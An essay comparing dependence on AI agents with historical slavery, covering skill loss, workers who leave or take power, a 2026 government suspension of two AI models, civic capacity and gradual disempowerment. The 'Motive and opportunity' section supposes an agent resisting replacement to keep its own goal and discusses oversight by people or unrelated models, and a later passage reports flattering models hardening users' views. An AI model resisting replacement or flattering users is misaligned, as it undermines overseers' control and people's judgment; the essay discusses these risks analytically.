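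If Tsipursky is right, AI agents could be worse for learning than the assistants in these studies. A support worker with an assistant still talks to every customer. If an agent handles the whole conversation, she may see only a summary, or nothing unless the customer complains. She would then miss the work itself, like a mistress who measured out the flour and later saw the finished cake.

An agent can also teach, as an enslaved tutor could, and it is available whenever the user has time. A programmer can attempt a problem before asking for help, ask for a hint instead of the code, or have the agent explain a solution and then write her own version. Whether she does any of this depends partly on her deadline. Sabinus could have learned Homer, but he wanted to impress people at dinner, and it was quicker to recite a line that someone else had just told him.

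As agents improve, practicing without them adds proportionally more to a worker's total hours. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take her ten hours alone. If an agent cuts each task to two hours of her time, she can finish them all in 20 hours. Doing one of them alone for practice raises the total to 28 hours, or 40 percent more. If a better agent cuts each task to one hour, the same practice raises the total from 10 hours to 19, or 90 percent more. A firm that had time for some unaided practice when its agent was mediocre may drop it after getting a good one.

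Firms and workers also have different interests in whether workers practice their skills. A firm that deploys agents wants the work done, and Tsipursky notes that most commercial evaluations measure little beyond how people perform with the tool. A worker keeps her skills when she changes jobs, but her next employer may have a different tool or none. A high school student gains almost nothing from a correct homework answer except what he learns by working it out.

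### When a missing skill matters

Suppose a person scores B at a job before relying on a tool, W with the tool, and U when she later has to work without it. If the tool is available for a share a of her work, her average score is aW + (1 − a)U. Relying on the tool raises her average as long as

a > (B − U) / (W − U).

The table shows how often the tool must be available for someone whose original score was 100.

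| Later score without the tool | If she scores 120 with the tool | If she scores 140 with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 33 percent of the time | 20 percent of the time |
| 80 | 50 percent | 33 percent |
| 60 | 67 percent | 50 percent |

By this measure, even a large loss of skill is worth accepting if the tool is nearly always available. Someone whose unaided score falls from 100 to 60 still averages 132 if she has the better tool 90 percent of the time. This is probably the right measure for most office work, where an outage only slows people down for an afternoon.

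The average is misleading if the tool fails when its user most needs to do well, and a tool that is available can still give bad advice. In an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, AI helped people finish more work, faster and better, on 18 consulting tasks. But on a problem the researchers chose because AI could not handle it, people with AI were less likely to find the correct solution than people without it. They had not had time to lose any skill, so they presumably trusted the AI too much. A person who had also lost the skill would be even less likely to catch the mistake.

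How long a skill takes to recover also matters. Thomas learned to wipe dishes in a morning, but a doctor who had never done a colonoscopy without AI could not make up the practice of 2,000 procedures during an outage. A hospital therefore has more reason to keep some of its doctors in practice than to make sure all its staff can do payroll by hand. Some doctors can practice less than others, as long as enough of them can take over and teach the rest.

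For beginners, a simple skill may be worth learning because a harder one depends on it. Rinta-Kahila worries that future programmers may not understand the foundations of coding if they never write code themselves. A student who never writes simple functions may later have trouble designing a large program. A senior engineer already understands those functions, so she could reasonably delegate work that the student should do himself.

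Many skills are fine to give up. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their own way, and most accept this because they get lost less often. But if a mountain guide loses the same skill, her clients could be in danger when her battery runs out. Giving up a skill can also be harmless when one person does it but harmful when everyone does, because nobody is left to teach it.

Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that once AI makes better decisions than people do, it will seem illogical for people to decide for themselves, and they could gradually lose the ability to think critically, make decisions and even care for one another. He expects this even if the AI acts entirely in people's interests.

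None of these studies tests a prediction this broad, because each covered a narrow skill over a limited time. People also practice critical thinking in many different activities. Someone who has an agent do her taxes still has to judge a rumor, choose a school or argue with her brother. She would have to delegate much more of her life to lose that practice.

Slaveholders delegated much of their work but generally kept up the skills they admired. Roman senators still made their own speeches, and Tocqueville described Kentuckians who avoided work but were keen hunters and duelists. They could not send a slave to speak in the Senate or fight a duel for them, whereas a person who has to give a speech today can have an AI agent write it. People who now develop an ability only because their work requires it may need other reasons to learn it, such as enjoyment, pride or an exam they have to take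 alone.

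## Dependence on workers who may leave, fail or take over

An owner can keep all his skills and still depend on his workers, because one person cannot do all the work. A planter who knew everything about cotton could not pick a hundred acres of it alone. He lost the crop if his workers left, and they might take his place if they ran his affairs or carried his weapons. He might also commit his government to keeping them, which could do far more damage than a few bad harvests.

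### Hegel's lord and bondsman

The best-known argument that masters are dependent comes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Scholars disagree about how to read it, but the main steps are roughly these:

1. A person wants others to recognize him as free and independent.
2. Two such people fight over this, and each risks his life. If one dies, the survivor has nobody to recognize him.
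3. So one of them, afraid of death, gives in and becomes the bondsman. The other becomes his lord.
4. The lord now has recognition, but it comes from someone whose opinion he thinks worthless. He also needs the bondsman's work for everything he consumes.
5. The bondsman has to control his own desires and work on things. In what he makes, he sees that he has a mind and abilities of his own.

The lord set out to be independent and now relies on someone he despises, while the bondsman has gained some independence through work.

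*What's Wrong with the Master?*, a 2025 Aristotelian Society paper, objects that the lord may not want the recognition Hegel assumes he wants. Frantz Fanon observed that the colonial masters he wrote about wanted work from their slaves and laughed at the idea of recognition. Masters can also get recognition from one another, as the philosopher Allen Wood pointed out, and Southern planters got it through their legislatures and duels.

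The paper mainly claims that mastery is wrong because the master dominates someone, whether or not the master is happy with the result. Slavery would have been just as wrong if it had been the most profitable system available. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how dependence harms the owner. A useful way to find out, suggested in a footnote, is to ask how the master would get by without the slave. A master who could work but would rather not is much less dependent than one who would starve.

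The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh applied Hegel's argument to automation in *The tragedy of the master* (2015). He thinks the main problem is that we remain the masters of machines, not the common worry that they will enslave us. We could become vulnerable because we need machines, and alienated because they deal with the material world for us. He defines work as mixing one's labor with nature, so repairing a machine counts as work but monitoring one does not. By that definition, most accountants were already alienated before computers. Coeckelbergh also questions his own argument, including whether it helps to think of people and machines as masters and slaves. He finds the comparison more useful for drawing attention to relations between people, such as who gains power from automation and who loses a job.

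### What happened when slaves left

In 413 BC, during its war with Athens, Sparta fortified Decelea in the Athenian countryside, which put an enemy army close enough for Athens's slaves to run to. The historian Thucydides wrote that more than 20,000 of them deserted, most of them skilled workers.

Southern planters believed that their main crops needed workers who could not leave. In 1853 William Price argued that cotton, sugar, rice and tobacco required "such labor as can be controlled", because a lapse at any stage would ruin the crop (quoted in a set of 2019 slides by Allen and colleagues). After emancipation, the total output of farms, factories and mines in the former Confederate states took nearly two decades to return to its 1860 level. Because the population had grown, output per person in 1880 was still almost 20 percent lower than in 1860.

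Economic historians agree that wartime destruction cannot explain such a large and lasting fall. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated in *One Kind of Freedom* (1977) that the hours worked per person among freed people fell by 28 to 37 percent. Claudia Goldin and Gavin Wright, among others, have debated the size of that drop. Much of it came from women and children leaving the fields. Frances Wallingham, a formerly enslaved woman interviewed in Georgia in 1938, said that under slavery she would still have had to work at her age, whether or not she was sick.

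When workers cut their hours, output per worker can fall even as output per hour rises. Suppose a plantation's land and tools stay the same, its workers cut their hours by 30 percent, and labor has a weight of 0.6 in production. Output falls to 0.7^0.6, or about 81 percent of its earlier level, but each hour of work produces about 15 percent more because there is more land and equipment per hour worked. In *The Baptist Question Redux*, Pseudoerasmus (2015) complains that historians often confuse output per worker with output per hour. Southern output per person also fell because incomes in 1860 had been unusually high and world demand for cotton grew more slowly after the Civil War.

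Much of the South's lost output reflected time that freed people now kept for their families and themselves. Planters bore more of the loss, and many adjusted badly. *The Ex-Slave in the Post-Bellum South* (Ransom and Sutch, 1973) describes landlords who insisted that Black people could not work productively without strict control and corporal punishment. But workers could now go elsewhere. The economist Stanley Lebergott, quoted on the blog Cafe Hayek (DBx, 2017), notes that Mississippi planters paid 50 percent more than South Carolina planters during the boom of 1867. About 20,000 freedmen moved to Mississippi in the 1870s, and planters in the older states had to raise their offers to keep workers.

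But planters still owned the land. Most freed people had none, so they had to work for some landowner, even if they could choose which one. This limited the planters' losses and let them keep relying on cheap labor for decades, which is why Delta planters tried so hard to get their workers back after the 1927 flood.

### Freedmen and slave soldiers

Claudius, who ruled Rome from AD 41 to 54, ran much of the empire's business through his own former slaves. Narcissus handled his correspondence, Pallas his accounts and Callistus his petitions. Emperors liked to use freedmen for this work because freedmen owed their positions to them, whereas a senator might want the throne.

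These men became very rich and sometimes made decisions for the emperor. In AD 48, Claudius's wife Messalina went through a marriage ceremony with another man. According to the historian Tacitus, Claudius began to soften towards her over dinner, so Narcissus told the guards that the emperor had ordered her death. Pallas then helped persuade Claudius to marry Agrippina. Tacitus was a senator and resented powerful freedmen, so he probably made Claudius look more helpless than he was.

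The freedmen's power came from deciding what reached the emperor and speaking in his name, and it did not outlast him. Agrippina drove Narcissus to his death soon after Claudius died, and her son Nero dismissed Pallas within months. Later emperors gave most of these posts to equestrians, members of the rank below senator, who had careers and reputations of their own.

In Egypt, slave soldiers took the throne. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who came to power in 1240, bought many Turkish boys from the steppe north of the Black Sea and had them trained as cavalry. Owners usually freed such soldiers, called mamluks, after training, but the men remained attached to their patron and to one another. Al-Salih trusted his mamluks because most of his other troops had once deserted him.

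He died in 1249 during a French invasion, which the mamluks helped to defeat. His son Turanshah then began to promote his own followers over them. In May 1250 they killed him, and within months one of their officers was sultan. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

The mamluks had a motive, because Turanshah threatened their positions, and an opportunity, because they were the best soldiers in the country. Claudius's freedmen had similar ambitions but no troops. Field slaves in most societies had the strongest motive but very little opportunity. The main exception is Haiti, where a revolt that began in 1791 led to independence in 1804.

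### A government committed to slavery

Southern slaveholders had less to fear from a takeover by their slaves than from a change in the law. Their slaves were worth about $3 billion at 1860 prices, and all of that value depended on governments continuing to treat people as property. Planters could save for a bad harvest, but their only protection against abolition was political power.

Slaveholders therefore tied their states more and more closely to slavery. Mississippi's leaders said in 1861 that their position was "thoroughly identified with the institution of slavery". The Confederate constitution barred its congress from passing any law against owning slaves.

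This made compromise difficult even when it was cheap. In late 1861 Abraham Lincoln drafted a plan to pay Delaware $719,200, or $400 each, to free its fewer than 1,800 slaves. Delaware had stayed in the Union and hardly depended on slavery, but its legislators would not pass the plan. As the Confederacy ran out of soldiers, some of its leaders proposed arming slaves. The Georgia politician and general Howell Cobb objected that "if slaves will make good soldiers our whole theory of slavery is wrong". The Confederate congress agreed to enlist them in March 1865, less than a month before Robert E. Lee surrendered. Slaveholders lost their slaves without compensation, and the war killed about one in five white Southern men of military age.

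Slaveholders who did not control their government did better than the Southern planters. British owners in the Caribbean were a minority interest in Parliament, and they accepted £20 million in compensation when it abolished slavery in 1833. The planters' control of Southern politics had protected their wealth for decades, but it also let them risk all of it on a war.

### Landed elites that kept power

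Many elites have lived off other people's work for centuries without losing control. English landowners did so from the Norman Conquest until well into the nineteenth century. In the 1870s fewer than 7,000 people still owned about four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Their long survival suggests that dependence on other people's labor is not enough to bring down an elite.

England's landowners survived a sudden loss of workers. The plague of 1348 and 1349 killed between a third and a half of England's people, and the survivors demanded higher pay. Landowners used Parliament to cap wages and the courts to enforce the cap. In 1381 rebels entered London, and the young king promised to free the serfs, but he revoked the promise once his forces regained control. Wages rose anyway, and serfdom slowly disappeared. The landowners kept their land, though, and many now rented it out. In much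 of eastern Europe, lords with more power over their peasants later tightened serfdom instead.

These elites had several advantages. They or their retainers had the best weapons, they sat as judges and legislators, and their workers were scattered across thousands of villages, which made it hard to organize. They also delegated selectively. Al-Salih had left the fighting to his mamluks, but an English lord who might never touch a plow still learned to fight and often served as a magistrate.

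The landowners eventually lost their dominance when trade and industry created wealth they did not control. Many families stayed rich by investing in mines, railroads and city property, which suggests that an elite's political position can weaken well before its income does.

### Two AI models withdrawn

Other people can cut off an owner's access to AI agents, even though the agents themselves do not run away. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts that three days later the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30 and access returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's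 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Legal commentators cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) believed this was the first time a government had enforced export controls against access to a running model, rather than against shipments of chips or transfers of a model's parameters. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the concern seemed to involve a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that this did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the legal scholar Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible and the facts murky.

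When the episode happened in June, customers had been using the two models for three days, and Anthropic's older models still worked, so most could go back to whatever they had used the week before. The consultancy Gartner's *First Take* on the episode therefore overstated the harm when it called relying on a single model "a fatal liability". Some specialists did lose something useful. CEPA, a policy institute, reports that the security expert Katie Moussouris concluded that the controls on Fable 5 harmed US cybersecurity.

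### Working without a chatbot

A longer test came in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks because of a dispute with the data-protection authority. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 software developers who shared code on GitHub, comparing those in Italy with those in France and Portugal. Losing ChatGPT reduced the Italians' coding activity by 6.4 percent, or about three fewer contributions for someone who would have made 50. Less experienced developers lost the most output. Use of new programming languages fell by 8.4 percent.

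In an earlier study, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared only the four days before the ban with the four days after. They found no significant overall effect, and less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. The longer study is more convincing on lasting effects, because harm to a project that takes weeks may not show up within four days. But both studies count contributions, which vary a lot in value. ChatGPT was also only a few months old, so every developer in Italy had recent practice working without it.

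More recent users may find it harder. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea, most of them students, to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. The participants put tasks off, accepted lower standards in their writing and misjudged how long things would take. One junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". A student said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment due that week.

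Some of them also felt the work was more their own, and two found people more helpful than the models. The diaries don't show how common these problems are, because Oh and colleagues chose participants who already depended on AI and had no comparison group. The participants also knew they would have their chatbots back in four days, so they could wait for their old arrangement to return, unlike a planter in 1865 or a firm whose agents had gone for good.

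### Renting from a developer

The planters suffered losses because their workers could leave and they had no good replacement. Owners who depend on AI agents are in the same position, except that a developer or a government decides whether to withdraw the agents. They can also lose their workers faster. Enslaved people left Southern plantations over several years of war, whereas every copy of Fable 5 stopped on the same evening.

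Developers can also change the terms for their own reasons. A week after Fable 5 came back, Mehta (2026) reported in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* that Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions and charge for it by use. Anthropic had also required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days, which it said helped detect misuse. A firm that rents its agents is in some ways more like a tenant farmer than a landlord, since the developer can raise the price or end access. But the developer needs customers, and competition limits what it can charge them.

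A firm can pay for a backup. Suppose losing its agents for a month would cost it $500,000, and a second model kept ready for $36,000 a year would prevent $400,000 of that. The backup is worth having if

yearly chance of a month-long loss > 36,000 / 400,000 = 9 percent.

The calculation assumes that the backup works when the firm needs it, but a second American model might not. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as available only to a small set of US companies, at the government's request. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system whose rules the administration had not published, so a firm could not be sure which models they covered.

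Foreign customers are the most exposed. An industry source told Axios that they would now have a harder time committing to American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). A firm is better protected if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because nobody can easily withdraw a copy it already has. The firm still needs chips, electricity and people who know how to run the model. Shared networks can also fail, as when an outage at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and other services in November 2025.

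### Motive and opportunity

AI agents already commonly have the kind of opportunity that Claudius gave his freedmen. An executive whose agents sort her mail, summarize reports and draft her replies depends on them for much of what she knows about her own company. Agents would have the mamluks' kind of opportunity only if governments let them control weapons or the systems that keep a country running.

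The agents' motives are harder to judge. Agents have no families to enrich or rank to lose, so the freedmen's reasons and Turanshah's threat don't directly apply to them. But developers cannot yet fully check what goals a model has learned in training. An agent with a long-term goal of its own could have a reason to resist replacement, because its replacement might not pursue that goal. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and the history of slavery can't settle the question, because a model gets its motives from training rather than arriving with them, as people do.

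Some people argue that advanced AI systems would have less reason to seize power if they had legal freedoms and could pursue their aims peacefully. The Roman and Egyptian cases give some reason for doubt, because Narcissus and Pallas were free men, as were most of the mamluks who killed Turanshah. Freedom may have removed one of their grievances, but it did not reduce their access to power.

Scattered peasants found it hard to organize, but copies of one model might behave alike without organizing, because they have the same training. An owner can stop an ordinary agent far more easily than Turanshah could have dismissed a regiment, though. It still seems sensible to delegate selectively, as English landowners did, with people keeping direct control of force, money and appointments. It also seems sensible to follow the later emperors, who gave important posts to people with independent careers.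 For AI, that might mean having people or unrelated models check an agent's work.

People could still use perfectly obedient AI to take over. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own citizens, so a ruler who needs their cooperation has to consider whether they will obey. Someone who controlled many fully compliant AI agents would not have this concern, unless developers had trained the agents to refuse such orders.

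### Who would defend AI labor at any cost

Southern slaveholders had great wealth that existed only because the law let them own people, and they controlled the governments that made the law. Abolition took away much of a planter's wealth. A firm that rents AI agents has no such wealth at stake, so if a government banned agents, the firm would lose a service and might have to rehire people. Developers, data-center owners and their investors are more like the slaveholders in this respect.

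These companies have political influence, but far less than the planters had through their control of a state legislature. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a Forbes article that lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the biggest government lobbyists. Lobbying need not mean opposing all restraint. Southern planters never offered to let Congress decide which of them could own slaves, but Anthropic, even while objecting to the June order, wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

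The US government showed in June that it could still stop a leading model within hours, but the model was new and the alternatives were good. An order to switch off every agent in hospitals, banks and tax offices would be much harder to give, especially if the people who used to do the work had retired. Patients and taxpayers would then resist, as well as investors. This difficulty could contribute to what Jan Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as institutions come to need them less. To keep the option of switching agents off, a government would have to pay for staff and procedures that look wasteful in years when it doesn't use them.

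## Civic capacity in societies served by others

A government that can't manage without AI agents might still serve its citizens well, as long as they can judge what it does and remove the people in charge. Civic capacity includes both abilities. Some defenders of slavery claimed that it gave free citizens the time and security to govern themselves, but some slaveholders feared that it made them unfit to govern anyone.

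### Leisure to govern, or practice in tyranny

Aristotle thought politics required leisure, which people who worked for a living did not have. In the *Politics*, he notes that some Greek states had once kept craftsmen out of government, and he advises citizens not to learn servile trades except for their own use. Slaves supplied the leisure, and Aristotle calls a slave an "animated instrument" in the passage where he imagines a shuttle that weaves by itself. By his reasoning, tools that worked on command could free citizens for politics without slavery.

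James Henry Hammond, the planter who despaired of finding an overseer who could keep records, defended Southern slavery in the US Senate in 1858. In his speech, which PBS reprints as *The 'Mudsill' Theory*, he said every society needs a class to do its menial work so that another class can lead "progress, civilization, and refinement". He compared the lower class to a mudsill, the timber at the base of a house. He also thought slavery made property safer, because Northern workers could vote and, if they combined, could take over the government and divide up the wealth. "Our slaves do not vote," he said. The Liberator Files' *Slavery Makes the South Strong* quotes his boast that the South combined political freedom with "entire security".

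Thomas Jefferson had taken nearly the opposite view in Query XVIII of his *Notes on the State of Virginia*, published in the 1780s. He described slavery as "the most unremitting despotism on the one part, and degrading submissions on the other". He wrote that children saw their parents rage at slaves and learned to do the same, and he thought only a prodigy could grow up that way with his morals intact. George Mason told the Constitutional Convention in 1787 that "every master of slaves is born a petty tyrant".

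Jefferson and Mason both owned slaves, so they knew the habits they were describing. But Jefferson also wrote the Declaration of Independence, Mason drafted Virginia's Declaration of Rights, and slaveholding Virginians held the presidency for 32 of its first 36 years. Owning slaves evidently did not stop planters from becoming capable politicians. Jefferson and Mason could still be right about character, because a man who debates politely with other planters may govern badly when the people affected are not his equals.

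### Public slaves in Athens

Athens had roughly 30,000 adult male citizens in the fourth century BC, and governing it required many of them to take part. The Assembly met about forty times a year, juries had hundreds of members, and every year the city chose a new Council of 500 by lot. Nobody could serve on the Council more than twice, so filling it for thirty years took at least 7,500 men.

Slave labor explains only some of this participation. Many citizens were small farmers or craftsmen who worked for themselves. The city paid jurors and, from about 400 BC, people who attended the Assembly, which suggests that poorer citizens could not otherwise take the time away from work.

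Slaves helped more directly by doing skilled work for the government. Most officials served for a year and had little experience, so someone else had to keep track of the records. In *Democracy's Slaves* (2017), the historian Paulin Ismard describes the city-owned slaves who worked as clerks, archivists, prison guards and coin testers. He argues that the Athenians gave expert jobs to slaves to keep any citizen from turning specialized knowledge into political power.

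Under an Athenian law of 375 BC, a public slave sat near the bankers' tables in the marketplace and tested silver coins. A trader who refused a coin the tester had approved lost whatever he had for sale that day, and a tester who neglected his duties got fifty lashes. Citizens therefore had to accept a slave's technical judgment, but the slave had no say in the law he applied.

The motive Ismard proposes is hard to confirm. Citizens despised working under someone else, so they may have left these jobs to slaves because they did not want them. Either way, relying on slave experts did not leave the citizens ignorant of government. A man who spent a year on the Council heard ambassadors, inspected warships and went through accounts, even if a slave kept the files.

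Poor citizens also rowed the warships. An anonymous critic of the democracy, whom historians call the Old Oligarch, admitted that it was fair for the poor to have more say than the rich, because the poor gave the city its power.

### Sparta runs out of citizens

Sparta's citizens lived off the helots, a subject people who farmed the land and handed over part of the crop. The citizens could not practice a trade, and they trained for war from boyhood. They needed the training partly to control the helots, on whom Sparta's magistrates formally declared war every year.

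This gave Sparta the best infantry in Greece, but its citizens had few other skills. Aristotle complained that the Spartans did well while at war and declined once they had an empire, because they had never learned to live at peace.

The number of adult male Spartan citizens also fell, from about 8,000 in 480 BC to probably fewer than 1,500 by 371 BC. That year Thebes defeated Sparta at Leuctra and killed some 400 of the 700 citizens who fought there. The Thebans then freed the helots of Messenia, who had fed much of the citizen body. Aristotle attributed Sparta's fall to its shortage of men.

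An earthquake and long wars killed many Spartan citizens, but the rules of citizenship also reduced their number. Each man had to contribute food from his own estate to a shared dining group. As fewer people came to own the land, poorer men could not contribute and lost their citizenship. Sparta could have lowered the contribution, but it found other soldiers instead. In 396 BC King Agesilaus sailed for Asia with 30 Spartan citizens, 2,000 freed helots and 6,000 allies. These substitutes may have made the remaining citizens less willing to share their privileges.

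Athens and Sparta both relied on unfree labor, so that reliance cannot explain why civic participation was much broader in Athens. Athens gave its poorer citizens public duties and paid them for their time, whereas Sparta expelled citizens who became poor.

### When planters taxed themselves

Slavery clearly damaged public debate in the US. From 1836 to 1844, the House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery, mainly at the insistence of Southern members. In 1856 the University of North Carolina dismissed a chemistry professor, Benjamin Hedrick, after he said he would vote for an antislavery candidate for president. These cases have more to do with protecting slave property than with the childhood habits Jefferson described.

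Planters were surprisingly good at raising revenue. In *Representation and Taxation in the American South, 1820–1910*, Jensen, Pardelli and Timmons (2023) collected yearly tax records for fourteen states. Property taxes provided most of the revenue, and the planters who dominated the legislatures paid most of these taxes. They still raised them substantially in some states when demand for cotton boomed and railroads could open up land far from rivers.

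They did so where their political control was safest, in states whose legislatures gave extra seats to counties with many slaves. Those states also spent more on railroads and built more track, without raising taxes on poorer white people. Jensen and colleagues conclude that landed elites will tax themselves if they control the government, expect to keep control, and want something that is hard to buy privately. This qualifies Gavin Wright's argument that planters had little reason to support better transport, since they paid for railroads that served their own land. They did not pay for schools, which would mainly have served other people's children.

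Reconstruction took that control away. Black men voted, and thousands took office. Southern governments made what Frieden and colleagues (2026) call "massive investments in education" and other public goods that slaveholders had neglected. Property taxes rose most where planters had the least representation and federal troops protected Black voters, and they fell when that protection ended.

From about 1890, eleven of the fourteen states used poll taxes and literacy tests to disenfranchise most Black voters and some poor white ones. With their control secure again, the planters accepted higher property taxes and spent more on universities.

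### Measuring a weakened state

Southern elites seem to have weakened the government between Reconstruction and disenfranchisement. *Slavery, Reconstruction, and Bureaucratic Capacity in the American South* (Suryanarayan and White, 2020) compared counties in the eleven former Confederate states. During Reconstruction, taxes per person were higher in counties where slavery had been more extensive. Afterward, taxes per person fell in those counties, and the local bureaucracy was weaker there.

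Few records show directly how competent a county's officials were, so Suryanarayan and White used mistakes in the 1880 census. People who are unsure of their age tend to give a round number, and a careless census taker writes it down. This produces too many people aged exactly 30, 35 or 40. Whipple's index measures the excess among people aged 23 to 62:

index = 100 × (people whose age ends in 0 or 5) / (one-fifth of all the people)

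If everyone gave an exact age, about a fifth of the ages would end in 0 or 5 and the index would be 100. Suryanarayan and White's *Online Appendix* gives an average of 132 for the Southern counties, which means about 26 percent of ages ended in 0 or 5. In the worst county the index was 265, or 53 percent. Their other measure is the number of government employees per person in 1880.

Slaveholders often kept enslaved people from learning their birth dates, so a county with many freed people could have many rounded ages in its census records even if its officials were competent. Suryanarayan and White addressed this problem by repeating the test with white residents only, and still found more rounding in districts with a larger Black population. However, poor schooling among white people could produce the same result. In addition, census takers worked for the federal government, so their mistakes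 are only indirect evidence about county offices.

The political history makes the interpretation more convincing. After 1877, Black men still had a legal right to vote and federal troops might return, so a future government might tax land to pay for schools. Landowners could guard against this by cutting the tax rate, but a new legislature could raise it again. Taxing land would be harder if nobody was left to value it and collect the money.

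Mississippi's Reconstruction government had stopped letting owners value their own land and given the job to county assessors. When the Democrats returned to power, they cut property taxes, limited county officials' power to impose them, and reduced the pay of state officials, teachers and school superintendents. In Louisiana, the tax rate had reached 21.5 mills, or 2.15 cents per dollar of property, and the 1879 constitution cut the ordinary rate to 6 mills. The tax on a plantation valued at $10,000 would have dropped from $215 to $60.

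Many poor white people stood to lose public services as a result. Suryanarayan and White think they accepted this to protect their standing above Black people, which a stronger government might have threatened. As evidence, they report that former slave counties with more inequality among white people had lower taxes and fewer officials. But the result depends on how they measure inequality. When they use landholding, they find less precise ages in the census but no clear effect on taxes or the number of officials.

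Elites have weakened governments in places without a history of plantation slavery. According to *The origins of state capacity*, a post on the blog Broadstreet, towns in colonial India where high-caste elites were dominant employed fewer officials after more people gained the vote.

### When being needed gives people power

Governments often answer to people whose labor, taxes or military service they need, as Athens did to the citizens who rowed its warships. But being needed does not guarantee influence. Foreigners and slaves also rowed for Athens without getting a vote. The American South depended on enslaved workers more than on anyone else, yet it gave them no influence because their owners could force them to work.

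People gain more influence when they can withhold what the government needs, or offer it to someone else. Nearly 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army, many of whom had escaped from slavery. In April 1865, Abraham Lincoln said publicly that he would like Black soldiers to have the vote. Planters still needed Black labor after 1877, but they could take away Black men's votes because the federal government had stopped protecting Black voters.

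Of the older arguments, Aristotle's seems to transfer best, since AI agents could give citizens more free time, but they might not spend it on politics. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The unemployed villagers had far more time, but they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in political clubs. They were also poor and discouraged, which people living comfortably on income from AI might not be. Athens, however, gave citizens specific duties and paid them to turn up, rather than relying on leisure alone.

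Jefferson's argument depends on someone having to submit to the owner's temper, and nobody has to submit when a child shouts at an AI agent. Flattery is a more plausible risk. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Citizens who bring that attitude to politics will find it harder to compromise.

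Among the historical cases, Athens's use of public slaves is the closest to how a government might use AI agents. A city council could let AI agents draft its budget and keep its records, while elected members decide what the money is for. But Athens owned its experts and could punish them, and its citizens had regular practice in government. A council that rents agents from a developer cannot see how they were trained, and its members may have no one else to ask.

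### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever rebels. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
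3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. For example, firms that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may struggle even to meet their basic needs.

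Compliant AI labor is enough for this to happen, because every agent could do exactly what its user asked.

Governments would need citizens less for taxes, for policing and defense, and for running the legal system. If AI wrote and interpreted much of the law, people might need an AI to understand their rights. In the milder version of the scenario, crime is low, public services work well, and elections continue but their results make little difference.

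Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a remedy in one area can cause problems in another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

Southern history supports the warning that rights can remain in law after people lose the power to enforce them. The Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, and it remained in the Constitution while Southern states disenfranchised most Black voters. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), a post on OpenAI's blog about the future of free society, opens with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" can restrain people who want power.

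The South needed Black workers and still excluded them, so this history is also a problem for the claim that governments treat people well because they need them. Governments have also given rights to people they did not especially need. New Zealand, for example, gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Being useful to a government probably helps people keep their rights, but organization, allies and shared moral beliefs have mattered too.

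*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Advanced AI needs chip factories, power plants and investors. If millions of people lost their incomes, unrest or falling demand might interrupt that progress before people lost control.

People might also notice the problem and agree to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would make this difficult, because firms and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not. But Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, when the trade was still profitable and other countries could take over some of it. Hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom could not vote, had signed petitions against it. So competition does not always prevent such a change, though the petitioners still needed Parliament to respond.

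Most proposed remedies concern institutions more than AI models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the scenario into a flowchart and concludes that much of the risk management would come after AI is in wide use, through how societies integrate it and meet people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

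### AI leaders argue over handing over decisions

In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should give to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Supporters of this view argue that refusing would be irrational or even unethical once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person.

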